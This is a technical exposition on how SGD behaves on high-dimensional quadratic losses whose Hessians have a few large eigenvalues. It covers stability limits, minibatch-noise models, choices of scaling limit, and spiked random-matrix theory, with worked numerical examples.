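# High-dimensional analysis of SGD on quadratics with a few large eigenvalues, and its use for deep networks

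## Quadratic objectives, SGD and spectra with a few large eigenvalues

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) fits a model's parameters to data by reducing the loss, a function that measures the model's error. At each step, the algorithm computes how the loss on a small random batch of training examples changes with each parameter. It then moves the parameters a short way in the direction that lowers the loss. Nearly all the algorithms that train neural networks are variants of SGD. A neural network's loss depends on millions or billions of parameters in a complicated way, and nobody can solve for the path that SGD takes.

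Theorists can compute how fast SGD reduces a quadratic loss, whose graph is a many-dimensional bowl. When there are many parameters, the loss curve hardly varies from one random run to the next. Its shape depends on how steeply the bowl curves in each direction. Trained networks often have a few directions of large curvature and a great many that are almost flat, so quadratics with similar curvature serve as a guide to how networks train.

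### The quadratic loss and its modes

Write θ for the vector of parameters and θ* for the point where the loss is lowest. A quadratic loss has the form

L(θ) = L(θ*) + ½ (θ − θ*)ᵀ H (θ − θ*),

where H, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. On a quadratic, H is the same everywhere. Any smooth loss looks roughly like this close to a minimum, because the formula is its second-order Taylor expansion there. Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*, a review of deep learning written for physicists, use this expansion to explain why curvature limits the step size.

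The Hessian is symmetric, so it has a full set of perpendicular eigenvectors, which are directions that the matrix stretches without turning. The stretching factor is the eigenvalue λ. It is also the curvature in that direction, so moving a distance s from the minimum along the eigenvector raises the loss by ½λs². The spectrum is the collection of all eigenvalues.

Plain gradient descent uses the exact gradient, which on a quadratic is H(θ − θ*). With step size η, the error eₜ = θₜ − θ* after t steps obeys

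eₜ₊₁ = (I − ηH) eₜ.

Now split the error into its components along the eigenvectors. These components are the modes. If cᵢ(t) is the component along the eigenvector with eigenvalue λᵢ, then

cᵢ(t+1) = (1 − ηλᵢ) cᵢ(t), and so cᵢ(t) = (1 − ηλᵢ)ᵗ cᵢ(0).

No mode affects any other. A problem in 10,000 dimensions falls apart into 10,000 problems in one dimension, each with a single multiplier. The loss above its minimum is the sum of their contributions:

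L(θₜ) − L(θ*) = ½ Σᵢ λᵢ cᵢ(0)² (1 − ηλᵢ)²ᵗ.

For most workable step sizes, the modes with large eigenvalues decay first. The online article *Why Momentum Really Works* explains that this is why the loss often drops steeply over the first few iterations and then falls slowly, because only the modes with small eigenvalues remain.

### The largest stable step size

A mode shrinks only if its multiplier lies between −1 and 1, which for a positive eigenvalue means 0 < η < 2/λ. Below 1/λ the component shrinks steadily without changing sign. At exactly 1/λ it vanishes in one step. Between 1/λ and 2/λ each step overshoots the minimum and lands on the other side, though closer in than before. Above 2/λ each overshoot is larger than the last and the mode diverges. Since every mode has to shrink, the largest eigenvalue sets the limit for all of them:

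η < 2/λ_max.

*Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the rule with a quadratic whose eigenvalues are 20 and 1. At η = 0.09 the multipliers are −0.8 and 0.91, and both directions converge. At η = 0.11 they are −1.2 and 0.89. The flat direction still converges, but the steep direction oscillates with growing amplitude, which makes the loss grow.

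The rule assumes that no eigenvalue is negative. Along a direction with λ = 0, the error stays constant and adds nothing to the loss. Along a direction with λ < 0, the multiplier exceeds 1 and the iterates diverge at any positive step size. For a network, Cohen and colleagues also stress that the rule applies to the Taylor approximation at the current point. If the largest curvature exceeds 2/η, gradient descent would diverge on that approximation, but not necessarily on the real loss, because the curvature can change as the parameters move.

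Gradient descent therefore uses a single step size for directions that need very different ones. The condition number κ, the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the smallest, measures this mismatch. The best constant step size for gradient descent is 2/(λ_min + λ_max), which shrinks the slowest modes by a factor of (κ − 1)/(κ + 1) per step. Momentum adds to each step a fraction β of the previous one. This raises the limit on the step size to (2 + 2β)/λ_max and, at the best setting, replaces κ by √κ in the convergence rate. Adaptive methods such as Adam instead rescale each parameter's step according to the recent size of its gradient. As Lavie and colleagues note, this equalises the steps only along the parameter axes, so it cannot fully correct a mismatch between eigenvectors that point in other directions.

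### Minibatches, streaming and repeated data

Computing the exact gradient means going through every training example before each step. SGD instead averages the gradients of B examples, where B is the batch size:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − (η/B) Σ ∇ℓᵢ(θₜ), with the sum running over the examples i in the batch.

Here ℓᵢ is the loss on example i. Averaged over random batches, this step equals the gradient-descent step. The difference between a single batch's step and this average is the minibatch noise, and its variance is roughly proportional to 1/B.

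Theorists distinguish two ways of supplying examples to SGD. In streaming SGD, also known as one-pass or online SGD, every example is new. In multi-pass SGD, the algorithm makes repeated passes, called epochs, over a fixed dataset of n examples. Practitioners usually shuffle the dataset at the start of each epoch and then go through it in order. Lin, Wu and Bartlett (2025), in *Improved Scaling Laws in Linear Regression via Data Reuse*, analyse a slightly different algorithm that draws an example at random from the whole dataset at every step, so some examples may appear more than once in an epoch and others not at all.

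Streaming is easier to analyze because each batch is independent of everything the algorithm has already learned. Developers have trained large language models in a similar way, using so much text that each passage appears about once. This is becoming harder to sustain. *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* (Yan, Wen et al., 2025) traces the growth of training sets from 300 billion tokens (word fragments) for GPT-3 to 36 trillion for Qwen3, and cites a projection that public text may run out as early as 2028. The obvious response is to train on the same text more than once.

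### Linear regression as the standard case

Linear regression is where most of this theory starts. The model predicts a number y from an input vector x by taking the inner product ⟨w, x⟩ with a parameter vector w. In the set-up of Yan and colleagues, the true labels are y = ⟨w*, x⟩ + ξ, where ξ is random label noise with mean zero and variance σ², and the loss on one example is ½(⟨w, x⟩ − y)². Averaging over all possible examples gives the population loss. The label noise is independent of the input, so the cross term averages to zero and

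L(w) = ½σ² + ½ (w − w*)ᵀ H (w − w*), with H = E[xxᵀ].

This objective is exactly quadratic, so no Taylor approximation is needed. Its Hessian is E[xxᵀ], which is the covariance matrix of the inputs when they have mean zero. We can therefore give the Hessian any non-negative spectrum by choosing the input distribution. No choice of w can reduce the loss below ½σ², and any loss above that is the excess risk. The minibatch noise comes from sampling the data, whereas many simpler models of SGD assume random noise added to the gradient.

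With a fixed dataset, the loss is still quadratic, but the Hessian is the average of xxᵀ over the n examples. Its eigenvalues can differ substantially from those of E[xxᵀ] when n is not much larger than the dimension, so streaming and multi-pass SGD can have different Hessian spectra even when the data come from the same source. How much this matters depends on the number of passes. Yan and colleagues proved that K passes over n examples do about as well as one pass over Kn fresh examples, provided K is small compared with log n, the smallest eigenvalue stays above a fixed positive level, and each run uses its best constant step size. For larger K, the gain from repetition levels off.

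Regression also makes it plain why SGD is harder to analyse than gradient descent. With a batch of one, the error follows

eₜ₊₁ = (I − η xxᵀ) eₜ + η ξ x.

The average of xxᵀ is H, so in the streaming case the average error still shrinks by 1 − ηλ in each mode. But a single input x usually has some component along every eigenvector, so each step also transfers error between modes. These transfers cancel on average, but they still raise the expected loss because the loss is quadratic in the error. Summing over separate modes therefore underestimates the loss of SGD, and a correct loss curve needs an extra term for the noise. The noise also places a separate limit on the step size. Lin and colleagues make the same comparison for a fixed dataset, where gradient descent follows the average path of their multi-pass SGD and the expected test error of SGD is never lower than that of the average path.

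One reason to use linear regression as a model of networks is that simpler systems can explain phenomena that puzzle people in networks. Grosse gives this reason for starting with it in *A Toy Model*, the opening chapter of a University of Toronto course on neural-network training. The two are also linked mathematically. Under a suitable scaling, as a network's layers become infinitely wide, its parameters barely move during training and the network behaves like linear regression on fixed features, which are the derivatives of its output with respect to its parameters. Lavie and colleagues add that practical networks often operate far from this limit. The features of these networks adapt to the task and their Hessians change over training, and a fixed quadratic cannot reproduce these changes.

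### Why a few large eigenvalues

Large isolated eigenvalues were found in regression long before anyone could measure the Hessian of a modern network. In *Second Order Properties of Error Surfaces*, Le Cun, Kanter and Solla (1990) considered a single linear unit with N independent inputs, each with mean m and variance v. With plentiful data, every diagonal entry of the Hessian is v + m² and every other entry is m². The vector of all ones therefore has eigenvalue Nm² + v, while the remaining N − 1 eigenvalues all equal v. Even a small nonzero mean creates one direction whose curvature grows with N and slows learning in all the others. Subtracting the mean from each input removes this large eigenvalue, which is one reason practitioners centre their data.

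With less data, the N − 1 equal eigenvalues spread out into a continuous band. Le Cun and colleagues computed the shape of this band as N tends to infinity with the ratio of examples to inputs held constant, and found that simulations with only 200 inputs agreed with it. This band is called the bulk of the spectrum. *Traces of Class/Cross-Class Structure Pervade Deep Learning Spectra* (2020) defines a bulk as a set of eigenvalues that seems to follow a continuous distribution when plotted as a histogram, and outliers as eigenvalues that each stand alone, away from the rest. An outlier well above the bulk is also called a spike.

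*Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning* (Sagun, Bottou and LeCun, 2016) computed exact Hessians for very small classifiers and found that most eigenvalues were close to zero, while a few were large and well separated from the rest. Networks trained to separate two clusters of points had two of these large eigenvalues. Enlarging the network only added eigenvalues near zero, but widening the clusters around fixed centres, so that they overlapped, made the top two grow. *Empirical Analysis of the Hessian of Over-Parametrized Neural Networks* (Sagun, Evci and colleagues, 2017) repeated the measurement with 2, 5, 10, 20 and 50 clusters, one per class, and the number of large eigenvalues matched the number of classes each time.

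They argued that this was to be expected because, near the end of training, the Hessian should be close to its Gauss–Newton part, the part that remains when a linear approximation replaces the network. That part is a sum of one matrix per training example, each with a single non-zero eigenvalue. If examples of the same class produce similar matrices, the sum has about as many large eigenvalues as there are classes. Their networks had only thousands of parameters, but Papyan (2018), in *The Full Spectrum of Deepnet Hessians at Scale*, found the same bulk and outliers in VGG11, an image classifier with 28 million parameters. Papyan judged that there were arguably as many outliers as classes. This early work on classifiers made the spiked quadratic an attractive model, but present-day networks may have different spectra.

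### A running example

Suppose a hypothetical Hessian of dimension 10,000 has ten eigenvalues of 50 and 9,990 eigenvalues of 0.05. Its trace, the sum of its eigenvalues, is 500 + 499.5 = 999.5. The ten large eigenvalues account for about half of the trace, though they correspond to only a thousandth of the directions.

The largest stable step size for gradient descent is 2/50 = 0.04. Without the spikes it would be 2/0.05 = 40, a thousand times larger. At a smaller step size of η = 0.001, the error in a spike mode is multiplied by 0.95 each step and its square by about 0.90, so the squared error falls by a factor of e (about 2.7) in roughly 10 steps. The error in a bulk mode is multiplied by 0.99995 each step, and its square takes about 10,000 steps to fall as much. If the error starts at 1 in every mode, gradient descent lowers the loss as follows.

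| Steps | Loss in the ten spike modes | Loss in the 9,990 bulk modes | Total above the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 250.0 | 249.8 | 499.8 |
| 10 | 89.6 | 249.5 | 339.1 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 247.3 | 247.3 |
| 1,000 | 0.00 | 226.0 | 226.0 |
| 10,000 | 0.00 | 91.9 | 91.9 |

Half of the loss disappears within the first hundred steps, and the other half takes tens of thousands. A larger step size speeds up the bulk only to a limited extent. At η = 0.02, the spike modes vanish in one step, but the squared bulk modes still need about 500 steps to fall by a factor of e.

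The table is for exact gradients. For SGD, Paquette, Lee and colleagues (2021) proved in *SGD in the Large* that on least-squares problems with random data, the loss curve approaches a deterministic one as the number of examples and the dimension grow together. Their result holds at a fixed step size, whereas older approximations let the step size shrink to zero. It also assumes that the largest eigenvalue converges to the top edge of the limiting bulk. Ten isolated eigenvalues, each equal to 50, violate that assumption however large the dimension becomes, so the spiked case needs a separate argument. The remaining questions are what one can compute exactly for such a spectrum as the dimension grows, and how much of the answer still holds for a network.

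## Choosing how spikes, noise and time scale with dimension

A limit theorem describes a sequence of ever larger problems, but in practice we have only one. The running example has 10,000 dimensions. Before applying a theorem to it, we have to decide what its spectrum would look like in a million dimensions, and the matrix alone does not determine this. The ten large eigenvalues might stay the same size, they might grow, or there might be more of them. The table extends the example to higher dimensions in four ways, where d is the dimension and every bulk eigenvalue stays at 0.05.

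| How the spikes scale | Spikes when d = 1,000,000 | Trace share of one spike | Trace share of all spikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed number, fixed size | 10 of size 50 | 0.1% | 1% |
| Fixed number, size grows as √d | 10 of size 500 | 0.9% | 9% |
| Fixed number, size grows as d | 10 of size 5,000 | 5% | 50% |
| Number grows as d, fixed size | 1,000 of size 50 | 0.05% | 50% |

All four sequences contain the same matrix at d = 10,000, where each spike accounts for 5% of the trace. Their limits differ, and in some of them the spikes no longer affect the loss.

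### Spikes of fixed size

If ten eigenvalues stay at 50 as d grows, their share of the spectrum, 10/d, tends to zero. The limiting density is a single point mass at 0.05 and does not include them.

The spikes can still matter to the loss, depending on how much of the initial error lies along them. Their contribution vanishes in the limit if the error is spread evenly over all d modes, but remains if a fixed fraction of the squared error lies along one spike. The same issue arises in ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large parameters. For a single spike of fixed size, *Preventing Model Collapse Under Overparametrization* (2025) derives the limiting risk assuming that the alignment between the true parameters and the spike also converges.

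In *SGD in the Large*, Paquette and colleagues avoid both complications by excluding isolated spikes and assuming that rotating the data matrix leaves its distribution unchanged. The second assumption spreads the initial error evenly over the eigenvectors on average. The density then determines the whole loss curve. Their limit on the step size, for instance, depends on the spectrum only through the mean of the density. In the running example, which has spikes, the density has mean 0.05 but the actual eigenvalues have mean 0.1, so the limit would be twice as large as it should be.

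### Growing spikes with a vanishing trace share

Paquette, Adlam and colleagues (2022) allow spikes to grow with d in *Implicit Regularization or Implicit Conditioning?*. For a dataset of n examples, they scale the Hessian to have trace n and assume that its largest eigenvalue is at most n·d^(−ε) for some ε > 0, so no eigenvalue exceeds a fraction d^(−ε) of the trace. Spikes that grow as √d satisfy this for any ε below ½ once d is large enough.

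Under this assumption, they proved that the loss of homogenised SGD approaches a deterministic curve, the solution of a Volterra equation. Homogenised SGD is a random process in continuous time, designed to have the same loss curve as SGD in high dimension. Connecting it to SGD itself requires a separate theorem with stronger assumptions. *Homogenization of SGD in high-dimensions* (Paquette, Paquette and colleagues, 2022) proves a version in which the largest eigenvalue must stay below a constant and no small group of examples may dominate a mode. This theorem therefore does not cover spikes that grow as a power of d.

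Marshall, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *To Clip or not to Clip*, give a partial result for streaming data. They analyse clipped SGD, which shortens any gradient longer than a threshold. They measure size by the intrinsic dimension D, which is the trace divided by the largest eigenvalue, or the reciprocal of the top eigenvalue's share of the trace. In the running example, D is only 20, although there are 10,000 dimensions. The losses of clipped SGD and its homogenised version differ by at most a constant times log(D)/√D, so the difference tends to zero whenever the top eigenvalue's share does. However, the constant can grow exponentially with the number of steps divided by D, and 10,000 steps in the running example is 500 times D. The bound is therefore useful while the spikes decay, but not for the much longer time that the bulk needs.

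### Spikes with a fixed trace share

When the spikes grow in proportion to d, the intrinsic dimension stays at 20 and the bound of Marshall and colleagues stops shrinking. This alone does not prove that the loss stays random, but a short calculation shows how it can. Take Gaussian inputs without label noise, a batch of one and a step size of 0.001, and suppose that the whole error lies along one spike. The input's component along that spike is √50 · z, where z is a standard normal variable, so one step multiplies the error there by

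1 − 0.05 z².

In about a quarter of steps, the multiplier exceeds 0.995 and the error hardly changes. In one step out of ten, the multiplier is below 0.865. The spike loses most of its squared error within a few dozen steps, too few for this randomness to average out. If the spike grows as d and the step size shrinks as 1/d, the factor 0.05 stays the same, so the error is just as erratic in a million dimensions.

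Balasubramanian, Ghosal and He analysed a model with this kind of spectrum in *High-dimensional scaling limits and fluctuations of online least-squares SGD with smooth covariance* (2023). Each input consists of the values of a smooth random function at d evenly spaced points, so neighbouring coordinates are strongly correlated. The leading eigenvalues and the trace both grow in proportion to d, so each leading eigenvalue's share of the trace approaches a constant. The run length is proportional to a parameter T, and the step size is proportional to 1/(dT), which is about T times smaller than in the calculation above.

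With such small steps, the randomness of the inputs averages out over the run. The loss then becomes deterministic if the variance of the label noise is small compared with d²T, but stays random in the limit if the variance is comparable with d²T or larger. Squared predictions in this model are of order d², so label noise keeps the loss random only when its variance is at least about T times that of the signal. The loss can therefore become deterministic even with a fixed trace share, but this requires small steps as well as a large dimension.

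### A fixed fraction of large eigenvalues

*Suspicious Alignment of SGD* (Deng, Liao and colleagues, 2026) studies how much of the gradient points along the eigenvectors with large eigenvalues. The paper is motivated by network Hessians, which have few large eigenvalues. But in its limit, the number k of large eigenvalues grows with the dimension d, because k/(d − k) is held constant. In the running example this ratio is about 0.001, so there are about 1,000 large eigenvalues in a million dimensions.

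The limiting density then has mass at both 50 and 0.05, and no single eigenvalue holds a noticeable share of the trace. This makes the mathematics easier because randomness averages out within each group. But the large eigenvalues now form a second bulk rather than a few spikes. Applying such a result to ten actual spikes replaces an average over ten modes with an average over infinitely many, which leaves out the variation between runs that ten modes would produce.

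### Keeping the density or keeping the spectrum

Much of this difficulty disappears if we let the curve depend on the dimension. A deterministic equivalent is a non-random expression that the loss approaches as d grows, and the expression may depend on d. Marshall and colleagues compute theirs by solving d coupled differential equations that contain the actual eigenvalues. They obtain a curve independent of dimension only by also assuming that the spectrum and the initial error converge. *Exact Risk Curves of signSGD in High-Dimensions* (2024) also uses one equation per eigenvalue to compare SGD with a variant that keeps only the sign of each gradient entry. The formula in *Hitting the High-Dimensional Notes* (2023) likewise contains the actual covariance matrix, and it covers many statistics besides the loss.

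The choice matters in the running example because a calculation from the limiting density would start at a loss of about 250 instead of 500 and leave out the steep early drop.

*High-dimensional limit of one-pass SGD on least squares* (Collins–Woodfin and Paquette, 2023) gives a proof that covers spikes of fixed size in the streaming case. It requires only that the largest eigenvalue stay below some constant as d grows, so the eigenvalue density need not converge and an eigenvalue may stand apart from the rest. Simulations suggest that the approach also works beyond quadratics. *High-dimensional Limit of SGD for Diagonal Linear Networks* (2026) treats a model that is linear in its inputs but not in its parameters. With 1,000 dimensions and power-law eigenvalues, homogenised SGD closely tracked the actual loss for a range of exponents.

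When a few spikes hold a fixed share of the trace, individual runs can scatter around the predicted curve even if the formula includes those spikes. Measuring the scatter requires a simulation at the actual dimension.

### Two models of minibatch noise

The simplest way to model minibatch noise is to add an independent random vector to the exact gradient at each step, with a covariance matrix that never changes. Deng and colleagues do this. If the noise has variance κ² along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ, the squared error in that mode settles at an average of

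ηκ² / (λ(2 − ηλ)).

For small steps, each mode keeps a loss of about ηκ²/4, however good the starting point. Noise in one mode does not affect the average loss in another, and it cannot cause divergence, so the stability limit is still 2/λ_max, as in gradient descent.

Real minibatch noise behaves differently. The gradient on one example is the input x multiplied by the prediction error on that example. Poor predictions therefore produce large noise, and the noise points mostly in directions where the inputs vary most. For Gaussian inputs and a batch of one, its covariance is exactly

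2L·H + H e eᵀ H,

where L is the current loss, including the part due to label noise, and e is the parameter error. Homogenised SGD keeps the first term and drops the second. For a fixed dataset, Paquette and colleagues arrive at the same form in *Homogenization of SGD in high-dimensions*. They start from the average, over examples, of the squared prediction error times xxᵀ, and replace it by the product of the two separate averages.

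In total variance, the ratio of the dropped term to the retained term is at most the top eigenvalue's share of the trace, which is 5% in the running example. But if there is no label noise and a single spike carries all of the error, the two terms are equally large along that spike. The approximation is therefore least reliable for spikes with a fixed share of the trace.

The spikes' share of the noise depends on the noise model. Under sampling noise with covariance 2L·H, each spike in the running example receives 1,000 times as much noise variance as a bulk mode, and the ten spikes together receive half of the total. They would receive a thousandth if the noise were instead added with equal strength in every direction. Sampling noise also creates a feedback loop, since noise raises the loss and a higher loss produces more noise. At a large enough step size, this loop makes SGD diverge even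 where gradient descent would converge. At a smaller step size and without label noise, the noise fades as the loss falls, and SGD can reach the minimum.

Paquette and colleagues object to independent added noise for a similar reason in *SGD in the Large*. Their equation tracked SGD on random least-squares problems, while the alternatives they tried were visibly biased. Fixed noise is still a reasonable approximation late in training, when label noise accounts for most of the loss and L hardly changes. The noise covariance should then be proportional to H.

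### The time scale

A step with a batch of one multiplies the prediction error on the example it uses by 1 − η‖x‖². The average of ‖x‖² is the trace of H, so a sensible step size is around 1/trace, or 0.001 in the running example. At that step size, the squared error in a mode with eigenvalue λ takes about trace/(2λ) steps to fall by a factor of e, which is half the reciprocal of the eigenvalue's share of the trace. This gives the earlier figures of 10 steps for a spike and 10,000 for a bulk mode.

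An average eigenvalue is 1/d of the trace, so SGD needs a number of steps proportional to d for most of the spectrum. Theorists therefore count time in units of d steps for streaming data. For a fixed dataset of n examples, one unit is usually n steps. If SGD samples with replacement, it uses about 63% of the examples in the first unit.

In this limit, the step size η shrinks as 1/d, but the noise still affects the loss. When η tends to zero at fixed dimension, the noise disappears because each step adds squared error proportional to η² and a unit of time contains about 1/η steps, making the total proportional to η. This leaves only gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. When η is proportional to 1/d, noise adds only about 1/d to the squared error in each mode, but the d contributions add up to a fixed amount. The random variation in this sum shrinks as d grows,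 so minibatch noise raises the loss curve without making it random.

In *High-Dimensional Limit Theorems for SGD*, Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath (2022) identify a critical scaling of the step size with dimension. For smaller steps, their summary statistics follow gradient flow. At the critical scaling, a correction to gradient flow appears, and for larger steps the statistics may have no limit. In their model of a signal hidden in a random matrix, the critical step size is proportional to one over the dimension, but this changes if the signal strength also grows with dimension. We therefore have to choose the scalings of the spikes and the step size together.

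With a step size of 1/trace and a million dimensions, spikes that grow as √d relax in about 55 steps, and spikes that grow as d relax in about 10. One unit of time is a million steps, so in the limit their initial decay happens at time zero, and any loss in those directions appears as a sudden drop at the start of the curve. Afterwards, minibatch noise keeps disturbing them, and they adjust almost at once to the current loss. Spikes of fixed size relax in about 505 steps, compared with 505,000 for the bulk. That ratio is 1,000 in every dimension, so the decay of fixed-size spikes is fast but not instantaneous.

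### The order of the limits

Most of these theorems fix a length of time and then let the dimension d grow. The theorem of Collins-Woodfin and Paquette reaches slightly further, to a number of steps proportional to d log d, but its error bound grows exponentially with the number of steps divided by d. Analyses of the end of training let the dimension tend to infinity first and time second, whereas a practitioner who trains one model for longer keeps the dimension fixed as time grows.

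The order in which limits are taken can change the answer. Consider a square matrix of independent Gaussian data, with as many examples as parameters. Its limiting eigenvalue density extends down to zero, and Paquette and colleagues found that with noisy labels the training loss falls as t^(−1/2). At any finite size, however, the smallest eigenvalue is above zero, so at a stable step size the loss must eventually fall exponentially. The power law describes the period before that, which gets longer as the dimension grows. The order does not always matter. Ben Arous and colleagues let the spread of their data clusters shrink to zero after taking the dimension to infinity, and they state that shrinking it along with the dimension gives the same equations.

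*Statistical Inference for Linear Functionals of Online Least-squares SGD* (2025) considers longer runs, of more than about d^(1+δ) steps for some δ > 0. By then the bias from the starting point is negligible, and a weighted sum of the parameters has approximately Gaussian fluctuations around its true value. Such fluctuations exist even when the loss is deterministic. For a model whose output depends on a single projection of the input, *Limit Theorems for Stochastic Gradient Descent in High-Dimensional Single-Layer Networks* (2025) finds that the path of SGD near a fixed point, when magnified, is a random process.

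The safest approach for a spectrum like the running example is to keep every eigenvalue, use sampling noise and count actual steps. The table lists the questions each choice can be used to answer.

| Choice | Suitable for | Unsuitable for |
|---|---|---|
| Spikes of fixed size, density only | The slow decay of the bulk | The early drop in loss, or a step-size limit when the spikes hold much of the trace |
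| Spikes of fixed size, full spectrum kept | The loss curve at the actual dimension, including the early drop | A single curve for all dimensions |
| Growing spikes, vanishing trace share | A deterministic loss curve with strong separation between fast and slow modes | The spikes' own decay, unless time is counted in single steps |
| Spikes with a fixed trace share | How much runs differ from one another | A deterministic loss curve, except with very small steps and limited label noise |
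| A fixed fraction of large eigenvalues | Average behaviour of two large groups of modes | Variation due to a handful of spikes |
| Added noise of fixed covariance | The noise floor late in training | Divergence caused by minibatch noise |
| Sampling noise, 2L·H | The loss curve and the effect of noise on stability | Exact noise along a spike that carries most of the error |
| Steps proportional to d or n, dimension first | The course of training | The final stage of a very long run at fixed dimension |
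| Steps growing faster than d | Confidence intervals for the fitted parameters | The early loss curve |

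## Computing the spectrum: bulk, outliers and deterministic equivalents

On a fixed dataset, the Hessian of linear regression is the average of xxᵀ over the n training examples, not the population covariance E[xxᵀ]. Write C for the population covariance and X for the n × d matrix whose rows are the training inputs. The Hessian of the training loss is then

H = XᵀX/n.

If the dimension d stays fixed while n grows, H approaches C. If d grows in proportion to n, the eigenvalues of H stay spread out around those of C. Random matrix theory gives the spectrum of H in terms of the spectrum of C and the ratio r = d/n.

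### The resolvent and the Marchenko–Pastur law

The eigenvalue density of H puts a weight of 1/d on each eigenvalue. Theorists usually compute it through the resolvent,

R(z) = (H − zI)⁻¹,

where z is any complex number that is not an eigenvalue. The trace of the resolvent, divided by d, is the Stieltjes transform of the density:

m(z) = (1/d) tr R(z) = (1/d) Σᵢ 1/(λᵢ − z).

This function diverges at every eigenvalue. The limiting density at a real number x is the limit of Im m(x + iε)/π as ε shrinks to zero.

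In the simplest case, C is the identity and the inputs have independent entries. Baik and Silverstein (2004), in *Eigenvalues of Large Sample Covariance Matrices of Spiked Population Models*, state the limiting density, which is the Marchenko–Pastur law:

The Marchenko–Pastur density is √((b − x)(x − a)) / (2πrx) for a < x < b, where a = (1 − √r)² and b = (1 + √r)².

When r = 0.5, the eigenvalues fill the interval from 0.086 to 2.914. Every direction has curvature 1 under the population loss, but the training loss has a condition number of about 34. If there are more parameters than examples, so that r > 1, a fraction 1 − 1/r of the eigenvalues are zero and the training loss is flat in the corresponding directions.

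### General covariance

For a general C, a short argument gives both the density and the resolvent itself. Since (H − zI)R = I, we have HR = I + zR, and HR is the average of xᵢxᵢᵀR over the examples. Let R₋ᵢ be the resolvent with example i left out. The formula for the inverse of a matrix after a rank-one change gives

xᵢᵀR = xᵢᵀR₋ᵢ / (1 + xᵢᵀR₋ᵢxᵢ/n).

Because xᵢ is independent of R₋ᵢ, the number xᵢᵀR₋ᵢxᵢ/n hardly varies in high dimension and stays close to tr(CR)/n. The denominator is therefore nearly the same for every example. Write its reciprocal as −z·s(z). Averaging over the examples then gives I + zR ≈ −z·s(z)·CR, or

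R(z) ≈ −(1/z) (I + s(z)C)⁻¹.

Putting this back into the definition of s gives an equation with s as its only unknown:

z = −1/s + r · (average of τ/(1 + sτ) over the eigenvalues τ of C).

*Limit theorems for sample eigenvalues in a generalized spiked population model* (Bai and Yao, 2008) uses this self-consistent equation for any limiting spectrum of C. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (2026) credits the equation to Silverstein and Bai (1995) and the theory of the approximate resolvent to Hachem and colleagues. For each z in the upper half-plane, the equation has one solution s in the upper half-plane. The Stieltjes transform m then follows from s = rm − (1 − r)/z.

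The right-hand side of the formula for R(z) is its deterministic equivalent. *Prediction-Only Distillation in Linear and Logistic Regression* (2026) defines a matrix Ā as a deterministic equivalent of a random matrix A if uᵀ(A − Ā)v tends to zero in probability for all non-random vectors u and v of bounded length. The two matrices can still have different eigenvalues. When C = I, the equivalent is m(z) times the identity, so its eigenvalues are all equal, while those of R(z) are spread out because the eigenvalues of H range from 0.086 to 2.914 at r = 0.5. For other covariances the equivalent is generally not a multiple of the identity, as *Anisotropic local laws for random matrices* (2014) emphasises. *Random Matrix Theory for Deep Learning* (2025) contrasts the high-dimensional setting with the classical case of fixed d, where R(z) itself converges to (1 − z)⁻¹I when C = I.

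At a negative z, the equivalent has a simple meaning for ridge regression. Adding a ridge penalty ρ to the sample problem has the same average effect as adding a larger penalty κ = 1/s(−ρ) to the population problem:

ρ(H + ρI)⁻¹ ≈ κ(C + κI)⁻¹.

With C = I, r = 0.5 and ρ = 1, the effective penalty κ is about 1.28.

### When a population spike produces an outlier

Suppose C has an isolated eigenvalue α with unit eigenvector v. A fixed number of such spikes leaves the limiting bulk unchanged, but the deterministic equivalent still shows where they go. In the direction v,

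vᵀR(z)v ≈ −1 / (z(1 + α·s(z))).

The left-hand side blows up at the eigenvalues of H. Outside the bulk, the right-hand side blows up only where s(z) = −1/α, and the self-consistent equation turns this into the position of the outlier:

ψ(α) = α + rα · (average of τ/(α − τ) over the bulk eigenvalues τ of C).

The squared overlap between v and the outlier's eigenvector of H is α·ψ′(α)/ψ(α), which follows from the size of the blow-up near the outlier. Bai and Yao proved that a spike produces a separate eigenvalue at ψ(α) when ψ′(α) > 0. Otherwise, its eigenvalue lies at the edge of a band or inside one.

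When every bulk eigenvalue of C equals 1, the formulas become

- threshold: α > 1 + √r
- position: α + rα/(α − 1)
- squared overlap: (1 − r/(α − 1)²) / (1 + r/(α − 1)).

The threshold is named after Baik, Ben Arous and Péché, who derived the limiting distribution of the top eigenvalue for complex Gaussian data in *Phase transition of the largest eigenvalue for non-null complex sample covariance matrices* (2005). Baik and Silverstein proved the position formula for real and complex data that need not be Gaussian. Johnstone and Yang prove the overlap formula in *Notes on asymptotics of sample eigenstructure for spiked covariance models* (2018) and trace the Gaussian version to Paul (2007).

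For r = 0.5, the threshold is 1.71 and the bulk ends at 2.91.

| Population spike | Top eigenvalue of H | Squared overlap with the true direction |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2.91 (bulk edge) | 0 |
| 2 | 3.00 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 3.75 | 0.70 |
| 5 | 5.63 | 0.86 |
| 50 | 50.51 | 0.99 |

Applying the position formula to the spike of 1.5 also gives 3.00, which is above the bulk edge, but ψ′(1.5) = −1, so this spike produces no outlier. Detecting it would take more than four examples per dimension, since the threshold falls below 1.5 only when r < 0.25. The spike of 2 does produce an outlier, but two thirds of the squared length of the outlier's eigenvector is orthogonal to the true direction. An outlier close to the bulk is therefore weak evidence about direction.

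Baik and Silverstein checked the outlier positions by simulation at r = 0.5. With d = 1,000, n = 2,000 and Gaussian data, spikes of 3 and 4 appeared at 3.78 and 4.59, compared with predictions of 3.75 and 4.67. With d = 100 and n = 200, they appeared at 3.55 and 4.66. These errors are about the size expected from Johnstone and Yang's central limit theorem, which gives a single Gaussian spike a standard deviation of α√(2ψ′(α)/n). This is 0.09 and 0.12 for the two spikes in the larger simulation, and about three times as much in the smaller one.

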